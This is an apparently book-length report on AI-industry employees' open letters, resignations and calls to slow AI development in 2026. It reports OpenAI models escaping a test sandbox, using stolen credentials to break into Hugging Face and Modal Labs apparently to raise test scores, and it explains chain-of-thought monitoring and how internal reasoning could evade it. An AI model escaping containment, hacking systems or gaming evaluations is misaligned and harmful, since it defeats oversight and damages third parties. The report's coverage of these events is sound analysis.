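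In Michigan, one of the five states where FLI advertised, voters elected Abdul El-Sayed, who wants to ban superintelligence, to the Senate and William Lawrence, who has called for a pause in AI development, to the House. The networks may have contributed to these results, but Lawrence built his campaign on opposition to local data centres, and Democrats did well across the country. Nobody can tell whether the $8 million changed any votes without comparing similar voters who did and did not see FLI's advertisements.

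The networks may have had more influence on what politicians proposed. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was in place. The idea closely resembles FLI's 2025 call for a prohibition, and El-Sayed based his own plan on the bill. Advocates had spent years putting such proposals into language legislators could use, though the summer's security breaches gave politicians a strong reason of their own to seek them out.

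## Two letters across companies in 2026

In 2026 employees of rival AI companies also began to organise together and signed two open letters. In February, nearly 1,000 people at Google and OpenAI backed limits on military AI that Anthropic had refused to drop. They wanted their employers to turn down a powerful customer. In July, more than 1,100 people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies asked the US government to help prepare ways of slowing AI development. They asked nothing of their employers, two of which endorsed the letter.

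### We Will Not Be Divided

Anthropic would not let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. The Pentagon wanted both limits removed. It was negotiating with Google and OpenAI at the same time, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk", a label that can shut a company out of military work.

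Anthropic's refusal would achieve little if a rival accepted the terms. The signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" wrote that officials were trying to split the companies "with fear that the other will give in", as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports. They thought this could work only "if none of us know where the others stand", so they published their position to create common knowledge among staff. However, staff could not commit their companies to anything.

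An early count had 175 signers from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI, according to The Decoder. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later put the total above 450, with almost 400 from Google, so nearly all the new signers were Google employees. More than 100 Google employees who worked on AI had separately written to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits.

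About half of the signers withheld their names from the public. An anonymous signature is credible only if somebody has checked that the signer works where she says she does. She might prove it with a message from her work account, but that leaves a record on her employer's servers. She also has to trust the organisers not to reveal her name. Readers have to trust that the organisers checked properly, because they cannot verify the anonymous signatures themselves.

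OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon anyway. Dario Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater", and Sam Altman appeared to criticise Anthropic in return, according to Fortune (2026). Staff at Google and OpenAI nonetheless filed an amicus brief supporting Anthropic in its legal fight with the government, saying they were acting in a personal capacity.

The letter may have influenced what OpenAI asked for in its deal, but there is no public evidence that it did. The 2026 signers needed two competitors to hold out together, so a single deal was enough to defeat their effort, whereas the Google employees who opposed Project Maven in 2018 only needed Google to give up a contract.

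### Pacing the Frontier

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is about AI systems that do AI research. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating this research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Companies and countries are under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. The signers therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

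Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter, and The Decoder says they helped organise it. It is unclear how they divided the work with lab staff. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode for its messages about a California safety bill.

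Employees passed the petition around privately before publication, as the Future of Life Institute had done with its pause letter in 2023. Rumours of it spread online on the morning of 28 July, and by the afternoon the organisers had published it with more than 1,100 names, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

A copy of the launch-day list, saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signers, of whom 867 are named and 267 are anonymous. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. The number of signers from OpenAI grew more than the number from Anthropic and eventually reached 394, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by three former OpenAI researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

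The table combines akrolsmir's launch figures with a slightly later count from El Patagónico's *Más de 1.100 expertos en IA reclaman poner límites a su desarrollo*. The last column comes from counting the anonymous entries on akrolsmir's list and is approximate.

| Employer | Signers at launch | Slightly later | Anonymous at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 550 | About a quarter |
| OpenAI | 330 | 369 | Under a fifth |
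| Google | 191 | 202 | About a third |
| Meta | 62 | 73 | Under a fifth |

The other 18 launch signers worked at smaller labs such as Thinking Machines and at companies including Microsoft and Amazon. El Patagónico found nobody from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

### What share of staff signed

On the evening of the launch, the AI researcher Andrew Trask made a rough estimate of the share of employees who had signed at each company. He divided each company's signatures by the number of employees LinkedIn showed for it, which gave 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, or about 4% for the three together. The blogger thezvi reproduces the estimate in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. With the later figure of 394 signers, OpenAI's share would be 3.8%.

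These percentages are rough. LinkedIn's headcounts include people who have left without updating their profiles and omit people without profiles. Trask counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, so he may have counted someone listed under "Google DeepMind, Google" twice. He also seems to have used only Google DeepMind's headcount, about 10,000, although people in other parts of Google, including its cloud business, signed too. The share for Google as a whole must be much lower.

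The percentages are of all staff, not just researchers. Some recruiters and salespeople signed the letter, but probably at a lower rate than researchers did. If half of Anthropic's staff did technical work, for instance, and supplied 90% of its signatures, about 18% of the technical staff would have signed. Senior people were especially well represented among the signers, who included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

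As with the June 2024 letter, the percentages do not show how many people declined to sign, because nobody has said how many employees received the petition before it was public.

### A letter that was easy to sign

The signers asked for the means to slow down later rather than for a slowdown itself, so people could sign whether or not they thought the time had come. Dean Ball and Micah Carroll of OpenAI, for example, could both agree to this request. Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan. Carroll wrote that the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

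The word "pace" helped the new letter because it covers anything from a brief delay to a long halt, and an executive can use it without seeming to oppose progress. The 2023 letter had called for a "pause", which no leading lab had obeyed. Korbak and his co-authors credit Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety at OpenAI, with coining "pacing" in this sense. thezvi also noticed that the new letter does not spell out the threat to human survival. He would have preferred it to, but thought a blunter letter would have had fewer signers.

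Signatories could add a personal comment, and 70 had done so at launch. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and compared it to a nuclear chain reaction. He could express his fear without committing the other signatories to it. This option probably attracted people at both ends of the argument, but it also makes the total number of signatures harder to interpret.

Addressing the US government may have done the most to make the July letter less risky to sign. The letter contained no complaint about the signers' employers. The June 2024 signers had asked their employers to give up control over what staff could say, and the February 2026 signers had asked theirs to refuse the Pentagon.

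Many managers signed the petition. The organisers put the most senior names at the top, beginning with John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of its other founders were also near the top, so Anthropic employees who signed were publicly agreeing with their chief executive. On launch day Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI said the world might one day need to pace AI development and that it hoped to help build the tools to do so. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Meta declined to comment.

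Signers who still felt exposed could withhold their names, and the share who did so has fallen with each letter. Four of the five current lab employees who signed in June 2024 were anonymous, as were about half of the signers in February 2026 and 24% in July. The letters had different signers and made different requests, but the trend is what one would expect if signing had become safer.

### Common knowledge and the race

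Schulman said he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that the labs may need ways to coordinate as AI speeds up AI research. A researcher at OpenAI may long have suspected that her counterparts at Anthropic and Google were worried, but after 28 July she and they could see each other's names on the letter, and each knew the others could too.

Whether that makes a slowdown more likely depends on what the labs want. Suppose two labs each choose to pace or race, and score the results in invented points. Each lab gets 3 points if both pace and 1 if both race, while a lab that paces when the other races gets 0.

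If a lab that races alone gets a payoff of 4, racing is better for it whatever the other lab does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used it to describe the labs' position. Both labs will race even if each knows for certain that the other is frightened.

But suppose a lab that races alone gets only 2, because a system built in a hurry could ruin the winner as well. Each lab would then rather pace if the other does. If a lab thinks the other will pace with probability p, pacing is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. Pacing is better when p is above one half, so a letter that raised p from 40% to 60% could move both labs from racing to pacing.

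Schulman's argument works only in the second situation. The letter's request suits the first, the prisoner's dilemma, where the labs need a way to check on one another and punish cheating. A penalty of 2 points for racing would make pacing the better choice even there. Schulman seems to want both, since he also asked the labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved.

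In practice the letter could have raised p only a little. It showed that many people at each lab wanted the option to slow down, but not that any lab would use it. Amodei appears to have been the only chief executive among the four largest labs to have signed by launch. The chief scientists at rival labs can advise their companies to slow down, but they do not make the final decision.

### What an endorsed letter measures

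A signature in July is weak evidence that an employee of Anthropic or OpenAI would risk punishment, because an employer that supports a letter has no reason to punish anyone for signing it. F in the earlier F/n model is therefore close to zero, and the number of signers hardly matters.

However, the endorsements appeared only on the day of publication, after more than 1,100 people had signed. Some signatories may not have known that their company would approve, though others could have guessed from the executives on the list or from OpenAI's part in the wording.

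People can also feel pressure to sign an endorsed letter, as they did at OpenAI in November 2023. There is little sign of such pressure in July 2026. Around nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed by the day after the launch, so not signing didn't make anyone stand out. Those who signed probably wanted what the letter asked for, even if they risked little by saying so.

Google and Meta, which did not endorse the letter, offer a somewhat better test. About a third of the Google signers were anonymous, a larger share than at either company that endorsed it. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Mark Zuckerberg told the New York Times on launch day that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Yet most of the 62 Meta signers gave their names. They may have been braver than signers at other companies, or they may have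 felt safe because Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed.

The 267 anonymous signers must have had some reason to hide their names, even with so many executives on the list, but not necessarily fear of their employers. A foreign employee might worry about her visa if the government disliked the letter, and others might want to avoid online abuse or keep their politics private. The February letter is a better measure of courage because its signers opposed a deal their employers were negotiating and a government that had just penalised a company for refusing one.

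Three of the seven people who signed the June 2024 letter by name also signed the July 2026 letter: Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, both formerly of OpenAI, who had since moved to Anthropic. All three had been willing to sign when it was risky and few others did, so their July signatures were no surprise. Most of the other July signatories had no such record, and signing in July did not show whether they would sign under those conditions.

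### The breach at Hugging Face

A week before the letter, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into other companies' systems. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a more capable research model. The models found a previously unknown software flaw that gave them internet access, then used stolen login details and further flaws to get into Hugging Face, apparently to improve their test scores, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

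Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when OpenAI worked out, days later, that its own test was responsible. Hugging Face's engineers counted 17,600 actions by the AI agents over two and a half days, according to The AI Daily Brief. The agents also got into Modal Labs, another technology company. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause some of its training. METR later investigated the incident.

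The AI Daily Brief calls the breach "almost certainly" the main catalyst for the letter. The breach gave people who had thought of runaway AI as a distant possibility an example from their own industry. The timing supports the Brief's claim, and so does Altman's change of tone. On the day the letter appeared, he said on a podcast that the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

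Other evidence suggests that something like the letter was coming anyway. On 4 June Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. The July letter follows that reasoning closely and mentions neither hacking nor Hugging Face. In their comments, Gao, Schulman and Google's Matthew Rahtz wrote about the speed of progress and the need to coordinate. A week would also have been a short time to agree on a text, consult OpenAI and collect over a thousand names from competing companies, though a motivated group might have managed it.

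Turnout at Anthropic was about three times as high as at OpenAI, whose models were responsible for the breach. If the breach had been the main reason to sign, one might expect OpenAI's turnout to be the highest. However, Anthropic has always attracted people who worry about AI, so comparing the companies cannot isolate the effect of the breach. Signatures grew faster at OpenAI after the launch, which fits the idea that its staff were catching up, but they could have been reacting to the breach, to their company's endorsement or to seeing that colleagues had signed.

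The breach probably increased the number of signatures and made it harder for companies to object, without being the reason for the letter. By his own account, thezvi had wanted to prepare for pacing before the breach, but the breach changed his opinion of OpenAI, and he now thought it might need to halt some of its work at once. The organisers could test this explanation by publishing the number of signatures for each day. A jump after 21 July would support it, while a list that was already long by then would count against it.

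### Critics of the July letter

Many critics asked why people who build AI needed the government to stop them. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive. The letter itself argues that if one lab stops alone, another takes its place. That is a fair answer for an engineer, but less convincing for Amodei or a chief scientist, who could have proposed a date for talks or stated the conditions under which their company would slow down. Samira Khan of Google DeepMind accused the signers of signalling moral superiority without taking action.

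People outside the industry may find the letter's explanation worse than no explanation. The AI Daily Brief points out that "competitive pressure" can sound to them like an unwillingness to stop making money while rivals keep making it.

Others repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Adam Thierer, a long-standing opponent of AI regulation, called it outrageous for the two leading labs to seek limits on the whole sector. The request is too vague to settle whether the charge is right, since it does not rule out a freeze on everyone's work, which would preserve the largest labs' lead.

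The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. The signers had asked for an international effort because of this concern, but they did not mention China or say what might persuade its government to join. The Trump administration had argued that international rules would hold the United States back. Some of its recent decisions also gave little reason to expect a careful scheme. According to Nolan, it had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to restrict another, with few clear rules.

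Those most afraid of AI complained that the letter was too timid. Nate Soares, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought it decent by the standards of 2024 but far from candid. The government would have learned more about what people like Gao believe from a letter that named human extinction and asked for a halt, but Ball would probably not have signed it.

### The open-weights letter

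Four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, Microsoft and other companies published a letter with a different aim. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* defends open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Willison counts 235 companies among its signers, including Nvidia and Amazon, with OpenAI joining later. The signers argued that closed models can also fail or fall into the wrong hands, and that outside researchers can find and fix more flaws in a model they can examine. Anthropic did not sign. In a response, Amodei opposed a ban on open-weight models but asked for mandatory safety tests on every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

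The Next Web's description of the two letters as a sudden reversal by the same companies is true of few of them. OpenAI endorsed both letters. Meta supported the open-weights letter as a company, while its chief scientist signed the July staff letter as an individual. Someone could also agree with both, because the open-weights signers did not ask for AI research to go faster and the staff letter does not mention open models.

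The two letters' proposals would still be hard to carry out together. Governments could most easily control the pace of frontier AI development if a few companies trained the best models and inspectors could monitor them. Once a company has published a model's parameters, nobody can recall them, and people anywhere can build on them. Neither letter committed OpenAI to anything, so it did not have to say how it would resolve this conflict.

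By August every frontier lab had adopted the word "pacing", which Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls a "more anodyne term". Amodei used it again in the title of an essay in September. OpenAI announced in August that it was pausing some work, and Altman said that its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic replied that its safeguards prevented behaviour that might require such a pause. Both companies slowed the release of some models or gave them to selected partners first, and continued to develop new ones.

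## A resignation at Anthropic and the response to it, September 2026

The people who signed the July letter could keep working, but Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned on Tuesday 8 September and said he was leaving the AI industry. His posts on X explaining why drew attention around the world. By Saturday, several researchers at three frontier labs had stated their own fears publicly under their own names, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for slower progress. It is hard to tell how much of this Coxon caused.

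### Five days in September

Coxon had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He moved to Anthropic early in 2026, partly because of its reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He found the company's safety work sincere. But he came to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at most tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal.

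Coxon's posts gave a different explanation for each company of why people who fear AI keep building it. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, in his account, understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

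Coxon thought it arrogant for a private company to take such a gamble on everyone's behalf. But he was more hopeful than his most quoted lines suggest. In the full thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives in Turkish, he wrote that warning shots such as the Hugging Face breach had made an agreement between American labs more feasible. He was less confident about avoiding a global race, and thought that doing so might require a temporary ban on improving models' abilities.

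Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied within about a day that Coxon was right. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

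Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that week that AI companies needed to "slow down". On Thursday Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, announced a new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. On Friday Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was "worried that AI will kill us all". Sam Altman told a staff meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On Saturday 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed.

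### What colleagues already knew

After Coxon's posts, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Another wrote that he "took the group chat public". The Irish Times quotes both in a report first published by the New York Times. If they were right, Coxon told his closest colleagues almost nothing new about one another's opinions. Coxon also wrote that many senior people chose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately".

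Members of a chat have common knowledge only of what they have told each other. A researcher in an encrypted group at Meta could not see what people were writing in a group at DeepMind. After Coxon's posts, staff at all the large labs were discussing the same text and could assume that their counterparts elsewhere had read it. The July letter had already created some of this common knowledge, but its message was more cautious.

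Connor Leahy of ControlAI told the New York Times that people had kept quiet for fear of seeming "too alarmist, too extreme". Anthropic staff had good reason to worry less about this after Hubinger publicly estimated the risk of human extinction and, within days, their chief executive was calling for slower progress. Meta's staff had less reassurance, because Mark Zuckerberg had complained in July that his rivals' talk was full of doom.

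The order in which people spoke fits Granovetter's threshold model. Coxon, who had already resigned, spoke first, followed by two colleagues and then people at other labs. But by the end of the week reporters were also looking for such statements, so some researchers may have become easier to notice rather than more willing to speak.

Resigning was still expensive. Anthropic was reportedly aiming to list its shares as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and Coxon left about five weeks before that. Employees who resign usually lose any shares they have not yet earned, so a colleague who wanted to follow him had a strong reason to wait.

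Hubinger and Marks also gave opinions rather than confidential documents. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. The researchers said the dismissals would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). By then it had probably become safer to say "I am frightened", but not necessarily to say what had happened inside a lab.

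### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Mishkin's Coalition began as an informal side project. It wants "stronger safeguards" at AI companies and aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". The Irish Times does not say how many members it has, which companies they work for or what they would do if a company broke a promise. The Coalition may have good reasons for discretion, because an employer could use a membership list to identify critics among its staff.

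When Mishkin announced the Coalition, she addressed people wondering whether to leave too, and encouraged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Coxon had not told everyone to resign either. He asked lab researchers whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions", which they could do without leaving.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes the leverage AI staff have, from an employer's perspective. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is defending his own strategy and gives no examples. If he is right, though, a few sought-after people can change what a lab does just by explaining why they turned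 it down.

People who already have a job at a lab need a different kind of leverage. If one of a lab's 100 pretraining researchers threatens to resign, her manager can let her go and reassign her work. If 30 threaten to resign together unless the lab admits outside inspectors, the lab may have to delay its next model. The Coalition could act as an information escrow for such threats and reveal them only when it had 30. It is not publicly known whether it plans to do this.

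This leverage may not last, because the labs are trying to automate the researchers' work. An engineer who stays to use her influence at the decisive moment may find that the company needs her less by then.

Six employees told the New York Times that AI workers were already urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. Amodei called only for slower improvement in September, and in November he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". His staff may have persuaded him to support slower improvement, or he may have reached that position without them.

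The exchange between Coxon and Hubinger shows one way that staying at Anthropic can be useful. A reader could dismiss Coxon, who trained models and did not run safety research, as someone who didn't know what the safety teams had planned. Hubinger ran much of that research and confirmed that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence. He had the authority to confirm this because he still worked there. But his staying also gives Anthropic the benefit of his work and reputation, which people who favour resignation object to.

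### The executives' own reasons

KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) notes that the executives agreed on the need for a slowdown only days after Coxon resigned. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei names two causes other than the resignation. He writes that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The Hugging Face breach had also alarmed him, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

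Several of these concerns were public before 8 September. METR published its investigation of the breach on 26 August. On Sunday 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every lab. Altman said pacing had been "a primary topic" at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

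The breach had also worried Coxon, who said that incidents like it had added to his concern until "eventually it kind of snapped". If the same events pushed both Coxon and his chief executive to act, the resignation and the essay would have come close together even if neither man had influenced the other.

The resignation more plausibly affected when Amodei published his essay and how people received it than what he promised. He could have written 3,800 words between Tuesday and Saturday, but he also promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and a company would normally need longer than four days to settle the legal and security questions this raises. A draft dated before 8 September would help to settle whether the resignation prompted the promise. On the essay's reception, the blogger Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*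 that Coxon and others had prepared the public for it.

Cynics saw the essay as publicity before Anthropic's share sale, but that seems an unlikely motive, since the company also has to describe its risks to investors in a prospectus. A more serious suspicion is that slowing all developers down would benefit whichever one was ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

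Coxon's influence on other researchers is easier to establish, because Hubinger and Marks were replying to him and the Anthropic group chat was discussing his posts. They might eventually have said similar things without the resignation, but probably not that week.

### What the executives agreed on

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier lab would admit a permanent team of evaluators from an organisation such as METR, who would check its training methods as well as its finished models. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

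Amodei thought slowing down had made little sense when the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in 2023. Models then could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believed an extra year or two would be far more useful now, because current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from.

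The other executives supported him but did not agree on what should slow down. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but said companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

| | What should slow down | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Work on the most advanced models, perhaps through a temporary ban on improving them | Coordination between labs or government action |
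| Amodei | The rate at which models improve, while training continues | Government support for some joint limits |
| Altman | Development at OpenAI alongside rival labs | Voluntary until there are recognised safety standards |
| Musk | Public release of new capabilities | Each company's choice |

A lab could meet Musk's standard while making faster progress than ever internally. Meeting it would do little to address Amodei's fear of AI systems that build their own successors, because such systems can do that work without being sold.

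### Antitrust law, China and Washington

Two people with knowledge of the matter told the New York Times that companies also feared a joint slowdown might be illegal. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, because customers usually end up with less choice or higher prices. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models by six months, a prosecutor or customer could accuse them of acting as a cartel, even if both were worried about safety. Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support.

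Antitrust law does not stop a lab from slowing down alone or admitting inspectors, which may be why Amodei could start with evaluators. If the companies believe, as they say, that rivals would overtake any lab that slowed down alone, the obvious remedy is to ask Congress for a narrow antitrust exemption or a limit that applies to all of them.

Neither remedy would bind Chinese companies, whose models had become competitive enough to make American executives fear losing their lead. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for this to matter. Amodei wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking its cooperation on safety. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development". The restrictions might give America time to slow down, but they also give China a reason to distrust an American slowdown.

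President Donald Trump also rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His opposition left joint limits stalled, because the companies said they needed the government's help to coordinate lawfully.

### From a post to testimony

On 5 October Coxon appeared before the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified by video. According to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. Musk's AI company did not send anyone, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce a subpoena against it.

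The council was considering a "kill switch" for AI systems that get out of control. Coxon said this might help in the short term but that "we need some kind of slowdown" in work on the most advanced models. Other bills would require outside approval of some systems before anyone could use them in the city and would let people sue developers for harm.

One of Menin's bills would give whistleblowers who report violations a share of the fines that AI companies then pay, which the federal whistleblower bill does not offer. The engineer in the earlier example expects to lose $220,000 in legal costs and lost shares by reporting. If she would receive a tenth of any fine and thought the city had a one-in-five chance of collecting it, the fine would have to be $11 million to cover her expected loss. The bill would reward only reports of violations, so Coxon's main complaint, that companies are racing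 to build something they cannot control, would probably earn him nothing.

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, has a video project called frominside.ai. Video can make a warning more persuasive because viewers see who is speaking. Appearing on video also exposes a current employee more than signing anonymously does, so the format may suit people who have already left.

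### What a 10% chance of extinction tells anyone

The most widely repeated part of Hubinger's reply was his estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or at 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Those questions set no deadline, so Hubinger's forecast is bleaker than either survey result.

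Coxon told the council it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI, but said only that this "could" end in extinction.

Even a precise number is almost impossible to check. Nobody will be left to check it if humanity goes extinct. If humanity survives until 2036, a forecaster who gave a 10% chance of extinction by then will have assigned a 90% chance to what happened, and one who gave 1% will have assigned 99%. The second did better by a factor of only 1.1, which should hardly change anyone's view of which forecaster to trust.

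At the hearing, Menin asked the companies to quantify the risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know and that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer also said that a company should not train a model without an "extremely strong case" that people could keep it under control. It would be more useful for a council to ask about that case, since outside experts could examine it and point out its weaknesses.

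Marks and Hubinger had said something similar publicly. Marks wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Other specialists can dispute that claim by pointing to a method that works. The claim is less memorable than an estimate of the chance of extinction, but a legislator can learn more from it about what is missing.

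Some of the attention was unsympathetic. Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also dismissed them, according to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, urged people to take the danger seriously without trusting the executives describing it, in Common Dreams' *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Members of Congress including Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley called for investigations, a sensible reaction to an alarming claim they could not judge for themselves.

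### Changes by December 2026

According to Amodei, outside evaluators had begun working inside Anthropic by November. This is the clearest change that followed his essay. Outsiders would need to know how often the evaluators objected to a training run or a release, and what the company did in response, to tell whether the change slowed anything down.

In late September, Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommended similar measures for the whole industry. The accord is voluntary and largely lets the companies police themselves. The White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

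In November Amodei suggested provisions for a federal law that Congress had yet to write. The law would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and govern the pace of progress more generally.

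## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, autumn 2026

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman promised to let outside evaluators into their companies. That same month, OpenAI's security team questioned three of the company's safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, about their contact with an outsider. The company dismissed all three around the start of October. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers replied that talking to people outside the company had been part of their work.

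### A paper and a proposal about readable reasoning

The three had begun working together before they joined OpenAI. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Balesni had helped start Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, and Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute. In 2025 they started a paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, with Korbak and Balesni as lead authors. Their co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

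A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. People or other AI systems can read it for signs that the model is planning to cheat or deceive. This works only if the model does its important reasoning in words. A model that did more of its reasoning in internal numbers, which Balesni described as AI "thinking inside their heads", would leave less to read. Such a model might also be more capable, so a lab that expects its rivals to build one has a reason to build one too.

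By the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, under which labs would agree not to pursue designs that stop people from reading a model's reasoning.

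Balesni says he discussed this with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it. He then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

Such an agreement is hard to negotiate without coming close to secrets. Each lab would want to know whether its rivals were building the designs in question, and a model's design, or architecture, is among the things labs guard most closely. The 2025 paper was easier to share because it only required agreement on why readable reasoning was useful.

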